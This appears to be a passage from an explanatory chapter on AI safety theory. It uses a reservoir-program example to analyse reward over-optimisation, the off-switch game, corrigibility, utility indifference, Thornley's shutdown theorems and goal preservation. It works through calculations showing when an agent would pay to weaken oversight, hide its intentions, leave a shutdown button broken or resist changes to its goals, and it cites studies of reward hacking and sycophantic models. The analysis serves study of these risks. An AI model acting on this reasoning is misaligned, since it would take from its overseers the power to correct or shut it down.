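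Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true utility that people gain per unit of resources spent on it. They show that the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and tends to zero. This result assumes that total utility and total resource use are each the sum of separate contributions from the attributes, and that the resources needed to increase an attribute by one unit never fall close to zero.

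The theorem doesn't guarantee a large loss, because how far the neglected attribute must fall depends on u. If it can't fall very far, the loss may be modest. The wetland can't have less than no water, so true utility can't fall below 4.90. If we replaced the square roots with logarithms, true utility would fall without limit as the wetland's share approached zero. The model also assumes that increasing any attribute always uses up resources, which isn't true of a wetland that filters silt for the turbines.

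### Two ways to make an incomplete proxy safer

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting level. Suppose the water is first divided 6, 2, 4 and the program may not touch the wetland's 4 units. The program splits the other 8 units evenly, making the division 4, 4, 4, and true utility rises from 5.86 to 6. Under this restriction, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is an equal gain in true utility. The restriction is hard to apply in practice because the robot has to leave unchanged many things that nobody has listed.

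The other remedy is for people to keep updating the proxy. This doesn't help with a robot that might waste resources, because it could destroy most of the wetland for a tiny gain in electricity before anyone reacted. The only way to prevent that is to switch the robot off immediately. But if the robot lowers an unmentioned attribute only when it needs the resources for a mentioned one, people can name the J attributes that are currently most sensitive, let the robot make a small change, and choose again. Each round improves the outcome until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are all equally sensitive. This works only if the robot moves slowly enough for people to keep up and doesn't interfere when they change the proxy.

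Using both remedies together leads to the best possible outcome. In each round, people name the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot changes only those two. Suppose the water starts divided 1, 3, 8. The robot evens out irrigation and the wetland to reach 4.5, 3, 4.5, which raises true utility from 5.56 to 5.97. If it next evens out electricity and irrigation, true utility reaches 5.99, and further rounds bring it as close to 6 as we like. This works because people know at every step which good they most want more of and which they can most easily spare. They have to notice that the wetland is drying out while there is still time to change the proxy, but they don't have to write down their whole utility function.

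### Why searching more plans selects for error

A utility function can include everything people care about and still give some outcomes the wrong score. Suppose the reservoir program uses a scoring model that estimates how good each plan's outcome would be for the valley. The estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error that is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Because the program picks the highest-scoring of many plans, a plan is more likely to be picked if its error is large and positive.

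Suppose all the plans are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0. The program then picks the plan with the largest error. On average, it overrates that plan by about 1.5 standard deviations if it compares 10 plans, 2.5 if it compares 100, and 3.2 if it compares 1,000. Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse.

The curse does no harm in this example, since all the plans are equally good. If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors do, and independently of them, searching helps. The program then gets a plan from 100 such plans that is about 1.8 standard deviations better than average, though overrated by the same amount.

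Comparing more plans does harm when the scoring model makes larger errors about some kinds of plan than about others. Suppose ordinary plans are worth 100 and the model's errors about them have a standard deviation of 1. Unusual plans, which resemble nothing in the model's training data, are worth 90, and the model's errors about them have a standard deviation of 10. If the program compares one plan of each kind, it picks the ordinary one about 84% of the time. If it compares 100 of each, the highest score is about 102.5 among the ordinary plans and about 115 among the unusual ones. Although the plans and the scoring model are no worse than before, the program now almost always picks an unusual plan, and the valley gets 90 instead of 100.

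Errors in a world model can also make a plan look too good, but experience usually reveals them. If the program predicts 130 units from the drained wetland and gets 50, it can revise its forecast. But a program whose utility function overrates grass gets the green field it predicted, and nothing has gone wrong by its own standard. Someone who wants the reeds back has to point out the error and have the power to correct it.

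### What happens with learned evaluators

Developers of language models usually can't write down what makes an answer good, so they train a reward model to judge answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because this training searches for high scores, it favors answers that the reward model overrates, just as an agent's search favors outcomes that its utility function overrates. This can happen even if the language model has no utility function of its own.

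In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues measured this effect by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As they optimised harder against a smaller proxy model, the gold score first rose, then stalled or fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much the amount of human feedback matters. They treat answers as independent draws from a normal distribution and prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

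σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. K limits how far optimisation can move the answers from those of the original model. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise this ceiling.

More data raises this ceiling slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For their smallest reward model, the highest gold score closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. That square root grows by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula gives only a ceiling, so it explains why the gains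 run out but not why true reward sometimes falls. True reward falls only if the errors are worse among the answers that optimisation favours, as they were for the unusual plans.

Training against a more accurate judge doesn't always produce a better model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge short stories, then used those judges to train other models to write them. A larger model served as the reference for quality. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often on pairs of stories written by people. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak rating from the reference.

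A judge can become more accurate without becoming more useful for training a writer. Training raised one reasoning judge's agreement with the reference from 60.0% to 83.2%. A writer trained against it reached a rating of 803 on the Elo scale, which ranks competitors by their wins and losses, and then fell to 501 as training continued. A writer trained for just as long against the untrained version of the same judge finished at 542. Testing a judge on a fixed set of human stories reveals little about its errors on the stories that a writer learns to produce to earn high scores.

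This experiment has important limits. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning wasn't the only difference between them. The reference was itself a model that answered immediately, and it had learned from Reddit votes, agreeing with them 79% of the time. A smaller follow-up with a different reference was inconclusive. Training a judge also helped in some cases. The best writer trained against an immediate judge reached 961 if the judge had been trained and 476 if it hadn't.

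Earlier studies also have mixed results. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work in which more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than weaker ones, and other work in which larger reward models led to higher gold scores. Whether true reward rises therefore depends on how fast the evaluator improves compared with the system it evaluates. Developers can also retrain the evaluator on new human feedback, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend updating the proxy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Wolf and colleagues, which found that retraining slows over-optimisation but that each round helps less than the last.

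Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that such errors will tend to be catastrophic when a sufficiently capable agent has a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They compare two robots whose behaviour reflects no knowledge of what people want. One moves at random and will probably fall over and lie there. The other is superintelligent and pursues a randomly chosen objective, and it may rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. It does far more damage because it is good at getting what its objective rewards.

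On this account, designers would have to supply an enormous amount of information about their preferences before such an agent could safely optimise its objective fully. Marklund and colleagues conclude that avoiding catastrophe requires limiting the agent's capabilities, and that the right limits would also make it useful. Their argument applies even if the agent doesn't oppose human preferences. An agent that maximised the exact opposite of what people wanted would typically do much worse than the catastrophes the paper considers. But the argument assumes that the objective stays fixed, so it applies less directly to a system whose operators can still correct it.

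### Penalties and the nearest unblocked strategy

Penalizing a plan that designers reject may not prevent the outcome they object to. Suppose they subtract 50 points whenever the reservoir program drains the wetland. Plan B now scores 80, below plan A's 100. But the program can also divert the stream that feeds the wetland, which avoids the penalty because it doesn't count as draining. Diverting the stream yields 128 units, only 2 fewer than plan B did before the penalty, so the program chooses it and the wetland still dries out.

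A penalty of 5,000 or an absolute ban on draining would give the same result. If the designers also penalise diverting the stream, the program might pump groundwater from under the wetland for 125 units. They could penalise the effect instead of the method, by subtracting points whenever the wetland's water gauge gives a low reading. The program might then keep a small pool around the gauge.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates the general pattern with an AI system whose goal is human happiness. At first the system tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. As they patch each new plan, the system turns to cocaine, then to a new drug that the penalties don't cover, then to paying people to administer heroin, and then to advertising the drug. Finally the system becomes too capable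 for them to edit, and it finds a way to make human brains produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

The argument has three preconditions. First, the system must choose plans based on their consequences, or search in some similar way, so that whatever made the forbidden plan attractive also makes similar plans attractive. Second, the range of plans must be too large and varied for the designers to check every similar plan. In noughts and crosses, they could ban the centre square and be certain that no other square did the same job, but there are many ways to dry out a wetland. Third, the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Chess has too many positions for anyone to check, but programmers don't need endless patches because they can define checkmate precisely.

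If any of these conditions fails, patches may be enough. A program that could choose only between plans A and B would leave the wetland alone after the first penalty. For systems that meet all the conditions, Arbital recommends listing the kinds of plan that are allowed rather than the kinds that are forbidden. A program that is allowed only to open and close the existing sluices can't divert a stream, even if nobody thought of that possibility. But it also can't use a harmless new method that its designers would have welcomed.

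In a comment on the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano largely accepts the reasoning but doubts that it describes anything people will build. He thinks a system that maximised an explicit goal, with patches to exclude bad solutions, would be hopeless for many reasons, so sensible researchers will work on other designs. In his view, if people can't define what they want, they should build something that doesn't maximise an explicit definition of it. One candidate is an "approval agent", which takes the actions its overseer would approve of.

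The reply to Christiano was that approval agents, once worked out in detail, will probably also search for the maximum of something. If an agent searched widely for the action with the highest predicted approval, the prediction could be wrong, and the search would find the errors. An agent that considered only a few ordinary actions would be less exposed to such errors. Christiano's objection therefore doesn't refute the argument about patches, but it limits the systems to which that argument applies.

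### Whether understanding what people mean is enough

In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a well-known example of a badly specified goal. In it, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours, the system has read the medical literature and proposed millions of compounds to test. Within weeks, it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Thorstad (2026) quotes and disputes this example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

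The goal in this example omits consent and the health of the test subjects. Adding deaths to the goal would not obviously fix it. At Russell's rate, each day of delay adds about 25,000 deaths, so dangerous trials might still score higher on lives alone if they ended early enough. But anyone who heard the request would understand that it didn't permit giving everybody cancer. The objection to Russell's example is that AI systems can now recognise this too.

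Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, make the objection for language agents, which are programs that use a language model to reason and store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. In an earlier experiment, Popov and colleagues wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The robot learned to turn the brick upside down. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would instead tell a language agent in English to put the red brick on the blue one. The language model doesn't treat turning the brick over as stacking it, so nobody has to find a formula for stacking.

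Thorstad tried a similar test with Russell's example, using GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model. He asked it to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it said it would not and gave moral reasons. Thorstad accepts that designers will sometimes specify goals badly, but he thinks it takes a further argument to show that a superintelligent system would be so bad at understanding instructions that the mistakes became catastrophic.

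The usual reply is that an agent can understand a preference without sharing it. The reservoir program, for example, can predict the residents' feelings exactly and still score outcomes only by energy. Similarly, a successful fraudster understands very well what his victims want without caring whether they get it.

This reply is right about the reservoir program but less decisive about language agents. A language agent's model interprets the goal as well as predicting the world, so its understanding of what people mean can affect which plan the agent chooses. GPT-4o not only understood the objection to the tumours but also rejected the plan. But it did so in a conversation, where it had no cancer research to speed up and no way to infect anyone. Its answer is weak evidence about what a system would do if it had a difficult task and could finish sooner by ignoring what people meant.

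The objection therefore depends on why a language model would follow an instruction as intended. Part of the reason is its training, and training can reward the wrong thing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves mention a robot that was trained on human approval to grasp a ball. It learned instead to hold its arm between the ball and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. They also cite language models that change their answers to suit what they expect the user to think. A model needs a good understanding of people to flatter them in this way.

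Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider whether an advanced language model might have its own goals and write plans that secretly serve them. They think this is unlikely because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, and because any long-term scheme would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could read it. The first reason is much weaker now that developers train language models specifically to act as agents. The second still has some force, at least when the model writes its plans down honestly and someone checks them.

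Even a system that always did what its instructions meant could bring about outcomes that some people reject. If the reservoir's owners told it to dry out the valley floor for building, it would do what they intended, and the residents would lose the wetland.

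## How human opposition enters the plan

The residents of the valley reject plan B, but in most of the calculations so far nobody has tried to stop it. Suppose the reservoir's operators agree with the residents and can halt the drainage partway through, which would leave the program with 40 units of energy for the year. The program still values only energy, so the opposition affects its choice of plan only by changing the yield.

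### Deterrence and the incentive to weaken oversight

Let q be the probability, according to the program's world model, that the operators stop plan B. Then

EU(B) = 130(1 − q) + 40q = 130 − 90q.

Nobody objects to plan A, so it is still worth 100. Plan B scores higher only if q is below 1/3. At q = 0.5, plan B is worth 85, so the program leaves the wetland alone.

In plan C, the program first uses 5 units to make the operators less likely to intervene, then drains the wetland. If this cuts q from 0.5 to 0.1, plan C is worth 130 − 9 − 5 = 116, and the program chooses it over plan A. Its preference for energy is unchanged, so whether it holds back or interferes depends on how easily it can weaken oversight. Such an agent can also gain by hiding its intentions from anyone who would stop it.

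If weakening oversight uses up c units and leaves a probability r that the operators still step in, plan C beats plan A whenever 90r + c is less than 30. At r = 0.1, the program would give up as many as 21 units to weaken oversight. The operators can therefore protect the wetland by raising c, or by ensuring that r never falls below 1/3 however many units the program gives up. The wetland is also safer if attempts can backfire. If a failed attempt made the operators certain to halt the drainage, the program would be left with 35 units, and it would need about an 80% chance of success before plan C was worth trying.

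If a harsher penalty left the program with nothing after a halt, instead of 40 units, plan A would beat plan B at any q above about 0.23. But the program would still choose plan C, because it would still be worth 112.

The incentive also exists when people have no objection to the plan. If there were a 20% chance that the operators would switch the program off halfway through plan A, for reasons of their own, and this left 50 units, plan A would be worth 90. The program would pay up to 10 units to prevent it. (Whether most goals give an agent a reason to survive is part of the argument for instrumental convergence.)

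### The off-switch game

The program in these examples has no uncertainty about what it is maximising, so the operators' objections give it no information about its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines how this changes when a machine tries to maximise a person's utility without being sure what that utility is.

"The Off-Switch Game" describes a game in which a robot moves first and has three options. It can carry out some act immediately, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the act and wait for the human to either let the robot go ahead or switch it off. The human knows what the act is worth to her, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value.

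Suppose the act is equally likely to be worth +60 or −40. Acting immediately has an expected utility of 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10. A human who judges perfectly will allow the act if it is worth 60 and switch the robot off if it is worth −40, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30. The robot therefore does best by leaving her able to switch it off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, then whatever probabilities the robot assigns, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the act might be good and might be bad. They compare this to a standard theorem that free information never lowers a decision maker's expected utility. Here, the robot learns that the act would have been harmful when the human reaches for the switch.

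A switch that turned the robot off at random would give it no such information. If lightning had a fixed chance of disabling the robot while it waited, waiting would be worth a weighted average of 10 and 0, which is less than 10, so the robot would act immediately. It defers to the human only because her decision depends on what the act is worth.

People make mistakes, so the robot has to allow for them. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the act is good or bad, waiting is worth

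0.5 × 60(1 − e) − 0.5 × 40e = 30 − 50e.

This is more than 10 as long as e is below 0.4. Above that, the robot bypasses her, even though it is still trying to do what is best for her. Sometimes we would want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

They model human error more realistically by making mistakes rarer when more is at stake. The probability that the human allows an act worth U is

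π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a more erratic human. At β = 20, she stops the good act about 5% of the time and allows the bad one about 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 26. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is how quickly the human's probability of allowing the act rises with the act's value, U, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions closely follow the act's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

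### What happens when the agent becomes certain

The robot's only reason to wait is its own doubt about the act. In the example with a fixed error rate, the benefit of waiting shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the act is good:

| Probability that the act is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which waiting is at least as good |
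|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 30 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 54 | 6.9% |
| 0.99 | 59 | 59.4 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0% |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and it loses something if the human ever makes a mistake.

Designers can't solve this by keeping the robot permanently unsure of everything, because it would have no idea which acts to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a similar trade-off, in which a robot that is too certain has less reason to let an irrational human switch it off, while one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful.

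Another objection is that an agent could learn all it can about what people want and then stop deferring to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about the act's value only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn from those instead, and then decide for itself. If the robot in the example could discover the act's value at a loss of k units, doing so would be worth 30 − k. Waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 25, so the robot would bypass her if k were less than 5.

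The off-switch game gives a robot a reason to accept correction while it is unsure what the human wants, but that reason disappears once it is sure. The human loses nothing by this if the robot has learned the right answer, but learning can also make an agent confident of a wrong one. Suppose the reservoir program wants to serve the residents but is unsure whether they care more about electricity in winter or in summer, and it has never considered that they might care about the wetland. After years of study it concludes that they care more about winter, so it no longer has a reason to accept correction. When they then tell it to stop draining, it attributes the request to human error, because none of the utility functions it considers possible would explain it.

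Designers can't assume that a machine will defer more because its overseers know more. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines a version of the off-switch game in which the human and the machine may each know things that the other doesn't. Giving either of them more information can make the machine defer more or less often, even when both choose the best possible strategies.

### Corrigibility and utility indifference

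Instead of relying on the agent's doubts, designers could try to make it accept correction whatever it believes. Nate Soares and colleagues set out this problem in 2015, calling an agent that accepts correction "corrigible". Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four conditions. A corrigible agent

- tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
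- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system develops.

These conditions are hard to meet in an agent that is otherwise good at its job. One proposal, usually called utility indifference, adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function so that it expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. In the reservoir example, the designers could give the program 90 extra points whenever the operators halt plan B, which makes plan B worth 130 either way. Plan C, which spends 5 units on weakening oversight, is worth only 125, so the program has no reason to choose it.

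The bonus has to be exact. A bonus of 80 points would make a halt worth 120, and the program would still gain by preventing one, while a bonus of 100 points would make a halt worth 140, and the program would try to provoke one. The right bonus also changes with the program's options and forecasts. In Stuart Armstrong's 2015 version, the correcting term varies to keep the agent indifferent.

Even an exact correction is flawed, because it removes the deterrent effect of a possible halt along with the incentive to interfere. Plan B now scores 130 however likely the operators are to halt it, so the program plans as though nobody will ever press the button. It begins draining even at q = 0.9, when it can expect only 49 units of energy.

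An indifferent program also has no reason to keep the button working. If repairing it takes 1 unit of energy, the program leaves it broken. If the button's wiring uses 1 unit a year, the program gains by disconnecting it. If the program writes a second program to run another dam, it has no reason to give that one a button. *Human Control* (2023) addresses part of this problem in its formal definition of shutdown, which requires any subagents (other agents working for the system) to shut down as well.

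Soares and colleagues recognised that indifference was not enough. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' summary of their result, this approach at best produces a robot that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Thornley (2024) also reports in *The shutdown problem* that Soares and colleagues found several ways in which agents with Armstrong's correcting term fail to be shutdownable.

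### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Thornley's version of the problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard, and they apply to a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximisers.

In the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These actions change the probability of a press but nothing else. The theorem has six premises:

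- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two gambles doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would do at the next step and uses this prediction to evaluate its actions now.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it tried to interfere with the button.
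- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two prizes, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
- Transitivity: the same condition as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a gamble between them that gives X a higher probability.

The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what will happen when the button stays unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what will happen after a press. The proof follows the reasoning in the reservoir example. Because the agent doesn't mind interfering as such, its three actions differ only in how likely they make each of the two prospects, and it takes the action that makes the prospect it prefers most likely.

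This result doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. The theorem also assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, so any lack of preference is true indifference. If the agent is indifferent between X and Y and prefers Z to X, it must also prefer Z to Y.

Thornley gives the example of an agent that prefers discovering more facts. It can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a short run with 4 facts to that long run. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short run or the long one, which often gives it a reason to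 interfere with the shutdown button.

Interfering usually takes time or energy, which the first theorem doesn't account for. The third theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes interfere anyway. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down immediately and shutting down after one more step in which it discovers nothing. Then it prefers discovering nothing in the first step and 101 facts in the second to discovering 50 in the first and shutting down before the second. It would give up 50 facts to keep the shutdown button unpressed. More patient agents would give up more, but patience also helps make an agent useful.

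This theorem still assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and completeness. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two histories with the same utility at every step and the same shutdown time.

To avoid these conclusions, designers must build an agent that violates at least one of the premises. Thornley finds no premise for which it is clear both that a useful agent could violate it and that doing so would keep the agent shutdownable. An agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead. Armstrong's correcting term violates Option Set Independence, but has the faults already described. Thornley is exploring incomplete preferences as a remedy, an idea that *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also discusses.

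The most natural premise to dispute is the one about button manipulation, since developers could train an agent to dislike interfering with the button. One of Thornley's two doubts about this training is that the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that its trainers tested. It could then interfere in other ways, much like the program that diverted the stream after its designers penalised draining.

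The dislike might also be too weak. If the reservoir program subtracts 20 points for weakening oversight, plan C is worth 96 and plan A wins. But if the wetland could raise the yield to 230 units instead of 130, plan C would be worth 186 after the penalty. A dislike that is strong enough during training can fail when the agent could gain much more by weakening oversight.

### Whether caring about people would be enough

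Thorstad objects that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. He compares the agent to a dog that has picked up something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it than not, but would rather drop it once its owner asks. An AI system could likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to shut down when people ask it to.

A request to stop could change the agent's decision in two ways. First, it is evidence that continuing may have terrible consequences, as in the off-switch game. Second, an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying the request and defying it, so the premise about button manipulation doesn't hold for that agent. Thorstad doesn't think this takes perfect alignment, and gives the example of his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but won't eat him.

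Thorstad is right that the theorems alone don't show that people would be unable to stop a catastrophe. They describe what an agent with certain preferences would do, but not whether anyone will build one. His reply, however, assumes that the agent's utility depends on the harm that prompted the request. The reservoir program's utility depends only on energy, so it would treat a request to stop as evidence that q had risen. This would lower the value of plan B and leave plan C at 116. Thorstad's argument also concerns only requests to stop an existential catastrophe, so an agent could comply with those and still resist an ordinary shutdown.

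Even an agent that cares about people may not want them to stay in control. Clark (2026) develops this point in *The Veto Variable*, where a "veto" is people's standing power to change or end what an agent is doing. He first claims that an agent can expect to achieve less of its goal as people become more likely to use their veto. The claim covers goals that can be achieved without human welfare and agents that expect no benefit from correction, and it assumes that everything else stays fixed, including the resources people supply.

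The claim is sound, but 130 − 90q already expresses it. Clark calls it "nearly analytic", meaning it follows almost directly from its conditions, and credits Thornley with an earlier formal version.

An agent that is certain of its goal may still benefit from oversight if it makes mistakes. With a 20% chance of a leak, plan B had an expected yield of 114 units. If operators who watched for leaks could keep the yield after a leak at 90 units instead of 50, the expected yield would rise to 122. A program whose utility depended only on energy would therefore give up as much as 8 units to keep them watching.

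Clark's second claim is that an agent whose goal is human welfare can't achieve it by getting rid of everyone, but might still weaken the few people who hold the veto. Suppose 10,000 people with equal welfare live in the valley, five of them operators, and the program maximises total welfare. If taking control from the operators destroyed all of their welfare, the total would fall by only 0.05%. The program would therefore take control whenever doing so gave everyone else a larger total gain.

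This arithmetic is correct, but the general result depends on Clark's stated assumptions that welfare adds up across people, that only the overseers can lose by the change, and that the agent sees no corrective value in oversight. He also assumes that the most the goal could achieve equals the population's total welfare, and says he has no evidence for this. If all 10,000 people are worse off under a program that nobody can stop, the loss no longer shrinks with the number of operators. If the goal forbids taking control from even one operator, no gain is large enough to justify it. Clark accepts that his claim fails in both cases.

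A program that values people's welfare doesn't automatically value their being in control. But it doesn't follow from Clark's argument that the program would seize control, since it might lose more than it gained by weakening the veto.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

Operators can also leave the program running and rewrite its utility function. Suppose they want to add the 40 points for a healthy wetland, this time with a reliable way to measure its health. After the change, the program would choose plan A, by 140 points to 130. But until the change is made, its utility function still counts only energy. The change would reduce the yield from 130 units to 100, so the program would give up as much as 30 units of energy to prevent it.

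Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it under the name "goal-content integrity". It applies only to final goals, because an agent has good reason to change its instrumental goals when it learns something new. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping a final goal may matter more than survival. If the operators erased the reservoir program but a copy with the same goal took over, the reservoir would produce just as much energy. It would produce less if the original program survived with a different goal.

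Bostrom also describes situations in which an agent might change its own final goals. It might want to be motivated by compassion, for example, or want to satisfy or frustrate other people's preferences about its goals. Storing part of its utility function might also use more resources than that part gains it. If a rule about rare floods used 2 units of energy a year and improved the program's decisions by only half a unit on average, the program would do better to delete it.

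Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the basic argument. They distinguish between choosing suitable means to an end and having good reasons for the end itself, and argue that giving up a goal is never a failure to choose suitable means. Keeping a goal may well make it easier to achieve, but on their view, once the reservoir program has given up its goal of producing energy, it no longer needs the means to produce it, so it has not failed to take a required means to any goal it has.

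An expected-utility maximiser would still keep its goal. It values only energy when it decides whether to accept the operators' change, so it chooses keeping its goal, which scores 130, over accepting the change, which scores 100. In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one commenter suspected that the disagreement was only about the word "goal". The commenter thought that the agents worth fearing want things the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, and so would refuse a pill that made them want the opposite.

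The objection is stronger against the broader claim that any agent good at choosing means will protect its goals. Some agents may not evaluate the future with their current utility function. If the program scored each year by the utility function it had in that year, it would favor the operators' change, because it would score 140 instead of 130. It could forecast and plan just as well as a program that resisted the change.

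### When changing a goal pays

An agent that judges everything by its present goal can still have reason to change that goal if others would treat it differently as a result. Omohundro noted this exception himself. For example, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function so that others would believe its threats and leave it alone.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) extends this idea to promises and bargaining. In its story, programmers consider switching off a machine whose utility function values only paperclips. The machine could promise to look after them, but it would break the promise once they were no longer a threat to it, and they would probably realise this. So it changes its utility function to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

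Similarly, suppose the residents would hand over solar panels that produce 35 units a year in return for a promise to keep the wetland, but they would have to do so before the program decided whether to drain it. Once the program had the panels, it could get 135 units by keeping its word or 165 by draining the wetland. The residents can work this out, so they keep the panels, and the program drains the wetland for 130 units. If the program first gave itself a penalty of 40 points for breaking its word, and the residents could verify this, they would hand over the panels. The program would then keep the wetland and get 135 units, 5 more than it would get without the penalty, which is a better result even by its original utility function.

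The residents respond to what they can see of the program's utility function, so the best plan includes changing that function, not just behaving as the new one recommends. Miller and colleagues say that an agent should make such a change if and only if it expects to do better by its current utility function. They think this condition will usually be met only if the agent cares how others treat it and others can at least partly observe its utility function. If the residents had no way to check the penalty, adding it would not win their trust.

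Miller and colleagues expect the effect to depend on the competition. An agent with a few powerful neighbours would probably change its goals somewhat to influence them. Among many equally capable rivals, where falling slightly behind could be fatal, it might replace almost all of its original goal with one suited to survival. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it doesn't have to worry about how others treat it, so bargaining gives it no reason to change its goals.

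## How the form of the utility function changes the plan

In most of the calculations so far, the reservoir program has scored plans by total energy. Every unit counts the same, no matter when or how the program gets it. Designers could choose a function with a different shape, and some researchers hope that the right shape would make an agent safer even if nobody could list everything people value. Each change results in less energy, and some of the changes stop working once the program builds another program to continue its task.

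### What the utility function scores

Suppose the designers give the program 40 points for a healthy wetland and a reliable way to measure its health. If only the state of the valley on 31 December counts, the program can drain the wetland in spring, run the water through the turbines, then refill and replant the wetland in December. The program gains overall if the restoration uses less than 30 units. The residents would go without a wetland for most of the year.

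A utility function over whole histories can prevent this, because it can also score what happens along the way. It might add points for each day the wetland stays wet, or subtract them if the operators never agreed to the plan.

The designers could instead score the program's own acts by subtracting 40 points if it opens the drain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a farmer upstream will drain the wetland. If a program gives a healthy wetland 40 points, its expected loss is 4 points, so it would use up to 4 units of energy to lock the farmer out. A program that scores only its own acts would do nothing to stop the farmer. This makes it worse at protecting the wetland, but also less likely to start controlling what other people in the valley do.

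Scoring a program's own acts offers little protection against what its successors do. If the program writes a second program to run the sluices, and the second one opens the drain, the first loses no points because it did not open the drain itself. A program that valued the wetland's condition would have a reason to write a successor that protected it.

### Whether maximising utility predicts anything

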